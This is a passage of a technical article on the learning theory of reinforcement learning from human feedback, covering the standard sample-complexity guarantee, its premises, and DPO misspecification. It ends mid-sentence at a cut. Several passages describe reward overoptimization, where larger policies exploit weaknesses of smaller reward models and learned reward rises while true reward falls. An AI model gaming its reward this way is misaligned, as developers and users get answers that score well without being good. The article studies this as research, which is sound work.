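# Assumptions of RLHF learning theory that fail in language-model practice

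## The standard guarantee and the pipeline it describes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many early applications were control problems, and the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

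Learning theory for RLHF studies how many comparisons are enough to learn people's preferences to within a given error, and to train a good model from the result. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a standard guarantee of this kind for rewards that are linear in known features. The guarantee assumes a cleaner procedure than the one developers run.

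### From prompts to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers make one by fine-tuning a pretrained model, which only continues text, on example answers. Theorists call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model that preference training starts from.

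The developers then draw prompts from a dataset and sample two or more responses to each. A labeller, who may be a paid worker or another AI model, marks the better response or ranks them all. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later work, OpenAI had labellers rank $K$ responses at a time and broke each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as Zhu and colleagues recount. A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons.

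The comparisons train a *reward model*, in the classic design a copy of the language model whose new last layer outputs one number, $r(x, y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability of preferring response $y^1$ to response $y^0$ depends only on the gap in reward:

$$P(y^1 \succ y^0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^1) - r(x, y^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

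If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, called the *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE). Because the formula depends only on reward gaps, comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine the absolute level of reward for that prompt.

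Last comes policy training. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that the full objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

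Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses that the trained policy generates, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy moves probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents these stages as the canonical pipeline but notes that production teams usually repeat them.

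Developers can also use comparisons without the reinforcement-learning stage. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons with no separate reward model, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, classes it as a one-stage method. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the objective above, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the remaining expression into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the likelihood of the comparisons a function of the policy, and the developer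 can maximize this likelihood directly.

*Best-of-n* sampling does not change the policy's weights. The system samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 3.6 for $n = 100$. The distribution therefore stays close to the reference policy even when $n$ is large enough to require considerable compute.

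### Post-training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer procedure called post-training, which Lambert divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and its relatives) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a checker decides whether an answer is right, for instance by running code against tests or matching a number to a known solution. This method uses no comparisons, so the theory of learning from comparisons does not apply to it.

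NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an October report on two open models, gives a fairly complete picture of how the components fit together. For the larger model, the team runs verifiable rewards and RLHF in the same training stage and routes each response to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. It then trains several specialist "teachers" from the resulting checkpoint. The alignment teacher, which specializes in chat, learns mainly by RLHF, and its training data include newly collected preferences. Finally, a single student model learns to match the teachers' token probabilities on text the student generates. The alignment teacher covers 20% of the prompts in the first round of this distillation and 30% in the second.

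The reward model for that teacher has changed too. It is now a *generative reward model*, a language model that reads the conversation and the candidate responses and writes out its assessment. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the earlier judge it was developed from, which NVIDIA trained by reinforcement learning to predict a score for each of two responses and a ranking of the two. NVIDIA made that judge larger because it saw larger policies increasingly exploit the weaknesses of smaller reward models.

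A judge that compares pairs of responses fits the classic theory awkwardly. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares all pairs among the responses sampled for a prompt, so a response's reward can depend on what else the policy produced. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score that doesn't depend on the other responses. The Nemotron 3.5 team instead compares every response with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B-it and averages the scores over several rubrics. Each response then has a single reward again, although the ordering might change with a different fixed answer.

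Other developers have moved further from comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models. The company uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy network itself serves as a generative reward model guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek still uses a small amount of human annotation.

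A rubric can replace comparisons. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns agents that write research reports, an AI judge gives each report an integer score from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The rubric reward is the weighted mean of these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and it requires no model of how a judge chooses between two reports.

Other recipes use comparisons indirectly, through a reward model already trained on them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new labels. It took the prompts from an older human-preference dataset, ignored the preferences during policy training, and scored new responses with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Any errors that model learned from its own training data carry over into policy training. *Rufus-Air* excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response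 met complex constraints.

Leading laboratories also still use human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve its models. The part of a 2026 pipeline that still learns from comparisons, then, is chiefly the reward model or judge for open-ended conversation, where no test suite can determine which answer is better. If the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues applies at all, it applies to this part.

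### The guarantee

Zhu and colleagues consider $n$ comparisons. Comparison $i$ consists of a prompt $x_i$, two responses $y_i^1$ and $y_i^0$, and a label $c_i$ that equals 1 if the labeller prefers $y_i^1$ and 0 otherwise. They assume that the true reward has the form

$$r_{\theta^\star}(x, y) = \theta^{\star\top} \phi(x, y).$$

The *features* $\phi(x, y)$ are a vector of $d$ numbers that represents the prompt and the response. In a language model, they can be thought of as the activations just below the last layer. The vector $\theta^\star$ holds the true weights, which are unknown. Feature vectors have length at most $L$, and $\theta^\star$ has length at most $B$. The weights also sum to zero, a normalization meant to make them identifiable.

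Write $z_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^1) - \phi(x_i, y_i^0)$ for the difference between the features of two compared responses. The *data covariance* is the matrix

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum likelihood estimate, and let $\delta$ be the probability with which one accepts that the guarantee may fail. Then for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

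$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}}.$$

The norm on the left is $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ is a constant that depends on none of the other quantities. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible when the data leave some direction unexplored; with a suitable choice it does not change the rate. For fixed $L$ and $B$, the error is therefore of order $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$. (The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the formula for $\gamma$ where its proof derives $2LB$; the version here follows the proof.)

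Ignoring $\lambda$, the square of the left-hand side is the average of $(z_i^\top(\hat\theta - \theta^\star))^2$ over the dataset, which is the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps on the pairs that the labellers saw. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for pairs whose responses differ in ways that the dataset's pairs do not.

The hidden dimension of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model is 4,096, so a linear reward on its last-layer activations would have $d = 4{,}096$. With 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.2. If $LB = 1$, then $\gamma$ is about 0.105 and the bound is roughly $1.9\,C$, while no true reward gap can exceed 2. Reducing the bound to $0.1\,C$ would take some 37 million comparisons, and about 35 times as many if $LB = 2$. The bound's numerical value is therefore of little use at this size, but it still shows how the data requirement scales. Halving the error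 takes four times as much data, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

### The proof and its seven premises

The MLE minimizes the average negative log-likelihood

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ c_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top z_i) + (1 - c_i) \log \sigma(-\theta^\top z_i) \Big].$$

The proof begins with the gradient of this loss at the true weights, which statisticians call the score. It equals $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i z_i$, where $V_i = c_i - \sigma(\theta^{\star\top} z_i)$ is the difference between the label and its predicted probability. Realizability, the premise that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted, ensures that there is a $\theta^\star$ at which to take the gradient. Bradley–Terry makes the mean of every $V_i$ zero. Because the labels are independent, the errors largely cancel in the sum. The single round of data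 enters here as well: if all pairs are in place before anyone labels them, the vectors $z_i$ are constants and only the labels are random. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\nabla \ell(\theta^\star)\|^2_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}} \le C_1 \, \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

with $C_1$ another constant. The $d$ appears because each direction in feature space contributes its own share of noise.

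A small gradient at $\theta^\star$ implies that the minimum is nearby only if the loss curves upward enough around $\theta^\star$. The second derivative of the loss is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$. The slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function is 1/4 at zero and falls towards zero on both sides. Since $\theta^\top z_i$ lies between $-2LB$ and $2LB$, the slope never drops below $\gamma$, and the curvature is at least $\gamma \Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ throughout the allowed set of weights. This step uses the logistic shape of Bradley–Terry a second time. It also relies on fixed features. If $\phi$ changed during training, the $z_i$ would change too, the loss could lose its convexity, and no single matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ would describe the data.

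Noise and curvature together bound the error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^\star$. Exact optimization supplies the inequality $\ell(\hat\theta) \le \ell(\theta^\star)$, from which it follows that

$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}} \le -\nabla \ell(\theta^\star)^\top \Delta \le \|\nabla \ell(\theta^\star)\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}} \, \|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I}.$$

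Solving for $\|\Delta\|$ gives the theorem that the error is at most the size of the noise divided by the curvature, with a term $\lambda B^2$ that comes from adding $\lambda I$. Zhu and colleagues remark that the argument still holds, with an extra term in $\epsilon$, if the optimizer stops at a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum.

What a developer wants is a good policy, and accurate weights are only a means to one. The value of a policy is its average true reward, and its *policy loss* is the shortfall from the best policy $\pi^\star$. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and let $v$ be any fixed vector that serves as a common baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of $\pi$ relative to the baseline is at most

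$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I} \cdot \|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The factor on the right measures *coverage*. It stays small when the compared responses differ in the directions in which $\pi$ departs from the baseline, and it can become arbitrarily large when they do not. If Zhu and colleagues choose the new policy by a lower confidence bound on its reward, they need this factor to be bounded for the best policy. Maximizing the MLE reward instead can fail at any sample size. The theorem again assumes exact optimization, because the new policy must be the true maximizer of its criterion. The theorem includes no KL penalty, but Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, which keep a policy in regions the data cover.

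Zhu and colleagues say that the linear model simplifies practice. They explain in a footnote that the features of InstructGPT's reward model could be trained further during reward learning, but that they hold the features fixed to make the analysis easier. The table compares the seven premises with common practice.

| Premise | Content | Role in the proof | Common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Some weights $\theta^\star$ give the true reward of every response | Provides the target of the estimate | Developers fit one network to the choices of many people, with no way to confirm that any single reward produced them |
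| Fixed features | $\phi$ is known and does not change | Keeps the loss convex and the data covariance a single matrix | Developers usually update the inner layers of the reward model too |
| Independent labels | Given the pairs, labelling errors are unrelated | Lets the noise cancel, so that error shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ | One worker labels many pairs, one ranking yields several, and one AI judge may label them all |
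| Bradley–Terry | Choice probability is the logistic function of a reward gap | Gives the noise mean zero and the loss its minimum curvature | People and AI judges choose by whatever process they follow; some judges score two responses jointly |
| Known coverage | The compared pairs vary in the directions that a good policy takes | Converts error in the weights into policy loss | Developers limit the KL divergence and seldom measure coverage itself |
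| Exact optimization | The estimate minimizes the loss and the policy maximizes its criterion | Gives $\ell(\hat\theta) \le \ell(\theta^\star)$ and the ranking of policies | Developers run gradient training on a non-convex loss and stop at a chosen step |
| Single round | All pairs are in place before labelling starts | Makes the feature differences constants | Teams gather new comparisons as the policy changes |

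### Experiments with a known reward

The failure practitioners worry about most directly is *overoptimization*, the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. Zhu and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2022) with observing it and connect it to the failure of the plain MLE. It is hard to study with human labellers because nobody can ask them for the true reward of every response at every training step.

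A *gold-reward experiment* avoids this problem by treating the output of a large, frozen reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labels pairs of responses in place of a human. The experimenter trains a second reward model, often smaller, on the labels, then optimizes a policy against that second model by reinforcement learning or best-of-n. Scoring the policy's responses with both models during optimization shows where the learned reward diverges from the gold reward.

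Some of the seven premises become true by construction in such an experiment. A true reward exists, and one can compute it for any response. The labels are independent if the experimenter draws each one separately, and they follow Bradley–Terry if each draw uses the logistic probability of the gold gap. If the response with the higher gold reward always wins, the labels contain no noise and Bradley–Terry holds only as a limiting case. The experimenter can also choose to use a single round of data. Realizability is only partly guaranteed, since a small reward model may be unable to reproduce a large one. Fixed features, good coverage and exact optimization are no more assured than in practice. If overoptimization appears in an experiment with logistic labels, disagreement among annotators cannot be the cause, which leaves the premises that the design does not guarantee. For the same reason,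 the experiment cannot measure how much harm real annotators do.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy that improved and then declined during training. The policy had 4 billion parameters and was trained against a judge of the same size, which had received special training and reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's "Gold" Elo rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the judge had a lower peak but stood at 542 at the same step. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy trained against the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout, peaking at 961 compared with 476 for the other. A separate comparison of judge checkpoints found that the judge most accurate on fixed test pairs need not be the best one to train against. An Elo rating depends on the opponents in the arena,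 so it is a less reliable measure than a frozen gold reward. Still, the result concerns the step from accuracy on collected pairs to the quality of a policy, where the proof relies on coverage.

### When a premise is false

If a premise of a theorem is false, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion can still be true. Suppose two workers label every pair and the second always copies the first. The labels are not all independent, but the $n$ records still contain $n/2$ independent labels and give the same estimate as those labels alone. The bound widens only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

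For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows, and they leave open how to remove it. Because this is an upper bound, it is not evidence that the error itself stays large. They also show that, with unlimited data, the true parameters still minimize the expected loss, although other parameters may minimize it too.

There are also failures that a better proof cannot fix. Suppose that length is one of the features and that the two responses in every compared pair have the same length. The labels then carry no information about how much people value length. Any method that learns only from these comparisons must assume a weight for length, and that assumption will affect how long the answers are when the policy is free to write longer ones.

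## Realizability: is the true reward in the model class?

In RLHF theory, realizability can refer to either of two assumptions. The first is that the true reward $r^\star$ belongs to the class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the reward model can represent. The second is that the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, which solves the KL-penalized objective exactly, belongs to the class $\Pi$ of distributions that the language model can produce under some setting of its weights. Zhu and colleagues need only the first assumption, since they let the policy pick any response.

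DPO depends on the premise about policies, because the only reward in its loss is the one the policy implies, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The rewards implied by the policies in $\Pi$ form a class $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, and $\pi^\star$ lies in $\Pi$ exactly when $r^\star$ lies in $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. In this sense, DPO is a reward-learning method whose reward class depends on the policy's architecture.

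Theorists rarely give up the assumption that the policy class contains the optimal policy, even when they relax others. For example, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the assumption that the link between reward gaps and choices is known, but its theorems still require the optimal policy to be in the class.

### What maximum likelihood returns instead

Suppose that no reward in $\mathcal{F}$ gives the true choice probabilities. Let $p^\star$ be the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $w$ be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The expected negative log-likelihood of a reward is the entropy of the labels, which no choice of reward can change, plus a weighted sum of KL divergences. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore returns

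$$\tilde r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{x, y, y'} w(x, y, y') \; \mathrm{kl}\Big(p^\star(x, y, y') \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The estimate is a projection of the truth onto the class. Stanford lecture notes derive the same result for any parametric likelihood. They refer for the exact conditions to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, in which White showed in 1982 that the estimator converges to a well-defined limit, which need not be the quantity of interest.

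More comparisons bring the estimate closer to $\tilde r$ but do not change the distance between $\tilde r$ and $r^\star$. The limit also depends on the weights $w$, and therefore on which pairs the developer collected. If the true reward is in the class, all the divergences can be zero at once and the weights do not matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the more common pairs have more influence on the result.

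The error from a misspecified reward class is hard to notice in training. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a monograph by White, remarks that estimates often remain asymptotically normal under quite ugly misspecification. They still converge, but to the wrong value. Held-out loss levels off too, but with one label per pair a developer cannot tell whether the remaining loss comes from inconsistent labellers or from a class that is too small. Refitting the model after reweighting the pairs is more informative. If the predicted reward gaps on well-sampled pairs move by more than sampling noise, the class is probably misspecified. Pessimism does not help, because the confidence region of Zhu and colleagues allows only for sampling error.

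### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO performs this projection onto $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, and they construct an example small enough to solve by hand. The example has no prompt and three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising $\theta$ makes $a_1$ more likely and $a_2$ less likely.

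Write $\alpha = \beta\theta$. Up to a constant, the implied rewards are $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. To match the true gap between $a_1$ and $a_3$, the policy needs $\alpha = 1$. The gap between $a_2$ and $a_1$ requires $\alpha = -1/2$, and the gap between $a_2$ and $a_3$ requires $\alpha = -2$. No value satisfies all three, so DPO has to compromise according to the number of comparisons $n_{ij}$ of each pair. From the slope of the loss at zero, $\alpha$ ends up positive whenever

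$$n_{13} > 2\,n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}.$$

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction when the pair $a_1$ and $a_3$ makes up more than about 65% of the data. The table gives the outcomes for $\beta = 1$ with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels. The reward model in the RLHF row can assign any three numbers, so it learns the true reward gaps regardless of how often each pair appears.

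| Training | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (best) | $a_3$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_3$, 5% for each other pair | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
| Two-stage RLHF, any counts | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With unbalanced data, DPO halves the probability of the best response and leaves the policy worse than before training. Policy realizability is the only assumption that fails. The labels contain no errors beyond Bradley–Terry noise, the optimization is exact, and the reference policy covers every response well.

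The example proves that such a reversal can happen but gives little indication of how often it does. A real language model has billions of parameters and can usually make one answer more likely without making a particular better one less likely. The same effect could still occur on a smaller scale. If most comparisons are between mediocre and bad answers, a constrained policy will fit those first, and the probability of excellent answers will change as a side effect.

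### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds a free offset $\delta$ to the implied reward of each response in the training data. The offsets must satisfy a constraint, because otherwise they could explain all the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing.

When $\beta$ is large, RLHF stays near the reference policy and changes the weights by approximately $\frac{1}{\beta} F^{\dagger} A r^\star$, where the columns of $A$ are the gradients of the response probabilities, weighted by how common each prompt is, and $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Adding an offset $\delta$ to the reward leaves this step unchanged if $A\delta = 0$. AuxDPO therefore allows only such offsets, and in large models it enforces this constraint with a penalty on each batch.

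In the three-response example, the constraint requires $a_1$ and $a_2$ to have the same offset. Setting $\alpha = -1/2$, with offsets of 3/2, 3/2 and 0, reproduces the true reward gaps exactly, whatever the counts. The result agrees with RLHF when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ the approximation is rough, and AuxDPO reaches an average reward of 2.20, compared with 2.42 for RLHF.

AuxDPO's gains over DPO are sizeable on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated responses, and tested it on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training questions also came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only the last block or a small low-rank adapter was trainable, as expected if a restricted policy class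 were the problem. However, AuxDPO's free offset for every response could also absorb mislabelled pairs, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Which method wins when a class is wrong

In the three-response example, RLHF has the advantage of an unrestricted reward model, which it will not always have. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the methods under every combination of correctly and incorrectly specified model classes. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and they measure a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. They also consider online DPO, which uses the current policy to help gather new comparisons.

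| Reward class | Policy class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal policy, which online DPO cannot improve on |
| Right | Wrong | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can fall short, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| Wrong | Right | DPO reaches the optimal policy; RLHF can fall short |
| Wrong | Wrong, with $\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_\Pi$ | RLHF and DPO return the same policy; online DPO can beat both |
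| Wrong | Wrong, with one of $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ strictly larger | RLHF or DPO can win, depending on the problem |

The two middle results, in which only one class is wrong, use the same construction. Responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally good and $a_3$ is worse, but the features of $a_3$ are exactly halfway between those of the other two. A linear reward must then give $a_3$ the average of the other two scores, and a constant reward fits the comparisons best. If the policy is restricted in this way, DPO stays at the reference policy, while RLHF learns the true reward and, for small enough $\beta$, moves probability away from $a_3$. If the reward model is restricted instead, RLHF learns a constant reward and stays at the reference policy, while DPO finds the optimum.

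When both classes are wrong, a better fit to the comparisons need not produce a better policy. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the reward class contains a single function, which ranks one of the two good responses below the bad one. That function predicts the labels worse than the constant reward that DPO learns, yet the resulting policy has a value of 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* also warns of this in its discussion of misspecified classes. In another construction, a richer reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but with the numbers chosen there, the difference in value is about 0.000005, which is enough for a proof but too small to matter in practice.

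### The comparison with limited data

Shi and colleagues think that the policy class is more likely to be wrong than the reward class, because the policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, and the optimal probability of a first token $y$ depends on what the reference policy would write next, through the term

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\exp(r^\star(y, \omega)/\beta)\big].$$

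This term can be complicated even when the reward is simple. (A related explanation, that judging an answer is easier than generating one, belongs with the experiments that compare the failures.)

The difference can matter even if both classes are right. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, while the look-ahead term makes the optimal policy depend on many more. They train the reward model with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. The reward model's squared error on the compared pairs is then at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas DPO's worst-case error is at least of order $d/n$.

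For $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 10$ and 10,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, these expressions are about 0.09 and 0.41. But $d/n$ shrinks faster as data accumulate, and the two are equal at around 200,000 comparisons. The result therefore gives RLHF an advantage only when data are scarce. That advantage also depends on the sparsity penalty. For plain maximum likelihood, which the standard pipeline uses, the proofs in the same paper give both methods an upper bound of the same order, $d/n$.

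Shi and colleagues tested the theory in gold-reward experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts and comparisons from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak and worse when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, the two methods again performed differently, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being too weak.

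When both are strong, the theory predicts a tie, but RLHF had an advantage that grew with the scale of the true reward. Their analysis suggests this is because online DPO's objective approximates the true one only up to an error that can be large when rewards are large. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models learned more from small samples than DPO's implied reward did. These results support the theory at small scale, but freezing layers makes a network harder to train as well as less expressive, so the experiments do not completely isolate the effect of realizability.

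### Model size in practice

InstructGPT looks like a clear case of a reward class smaller than the policy class. The policies in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model had 6 billion. They add that developers seldom use a reward model larger than the policy.

Labellers nevertheless preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so a small reward model was evidently good enough to improve a much larger policy a great deal. This does not show that the true reward was in the reward model's class, because the comparison was with an untuned model rather than the best attainable policy. The difference in size does not show that the true reward was outside the class either. A network with 6 billion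 parameters can represent extremely complicated functions, and people's preferences between chat answers might be simpler than the task of writing those answers.

NVIDIA found that larger policies exploited the weaknesses of its smaller reward models, which is more direct evidence that reward model size matters. But a larger pretrained model also starts with more knowledge and learns more from the same comparisons, so size could help by improving estimation even if the smaller model class was already adequate.

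### Are large networks big enough?

Many practitioners would answer that modern networks can represent nearly any reward, and that data and optimization are the real limits. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, provide a theorem that partly supports them. For a network with depth of order $D$ and width of order $W$, the expected DPO loss exceeds the best possible by at most

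$$C\,(DW)^{-4s/m} + \text{structural error} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $m$ is the input dimension, and $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the target score is. The error from limited capacity vanishes as the network grows, but the structural error does not depend on the network. The structural error is zero if preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Approximate optimization adds a further term.

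The first term may vanish very slowly. Even for $s = 1$ and only 100 input dimensions, halving it requires multiplying $DW$ by $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. This is an upper bound for every equally smooth target, and a real reward may have much more structure for a network to exploit. The theorem guarantees that a large enough network exists, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the current one is large enough.

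Enlarging the class can also increase the sampling error in the same formula. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions, on synthetic data and three real preference datasets. They attribute this to disagreements among annotators that a richer representation exposes and that no single reward can resolve. That can be only part of the explanation, because a finer representation still allows every reward that a coarser one does. With unlimited data, exact fitting and no restriction on the scoring function, the lowest achievable loss could not rise as the representation gets finer. Where the loss does rise, limited data, imperfect fitting or a restricted scoring function must be involved, as the practitioners' answer would suggest.

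If there is a true reward to learn, a reward model with billions of parameters can probably approximate it closely. But the standard guarantee, the bound of Zhu and colleagues, requires the model class to be small as well as to contain the true reward, because the amount of data needed grows with the number of features. A network large enough to meet the second requirement is too large to meet the first. Many rewards in a very large class fit the collected comparisons about equally well but disagree about other responses, and the theorem gives no useful bound on how much they disagree.

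The case for realizability is weaker for policies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no network of practical size can represent every distribution over them. How closely a network can approximate $\pi^\star$ depends on how well it can compute the look-ahead term at every token. Training only a low-rank adapter narrows the class further, and with DPO there is no separate reward model to compensate.

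## Fixed features: does the representation stay still during training?

The standard guarantee assumes that the developer freezes the network and fits only its last layer, which keeps the reward class small. The features $\phi$ and their number $d$ are then known before labeling starts, and the compared pairs alone determine the covariance $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$. This matrix sets the shape of the confidence set around the estimated weights. The set is narrow in directions where paired responses differ a lot and wide where they hardly differ.

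Zhu and colleagues hold $\phi$ fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis", and this greatly affects the size of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The earlier figure of 0.2, for 100,000 comparisons, counts only the 4,096 features of the last layer. If the developer trains every weight of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and each weight counts as a dimension, the figure is about 265, and the bound is too large to guarantee anything. Low-rank adapters, which add small trainable matrices to a frozen network, do not reduce the figure enough. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million parameters, has about 295,000 weights, and $\sqrt{d/n}$ is still 1.7.

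Counting weights is too crude, however. In the proof, $d$ enters through the noise in the gradient, and the expected size of that noise satisfies

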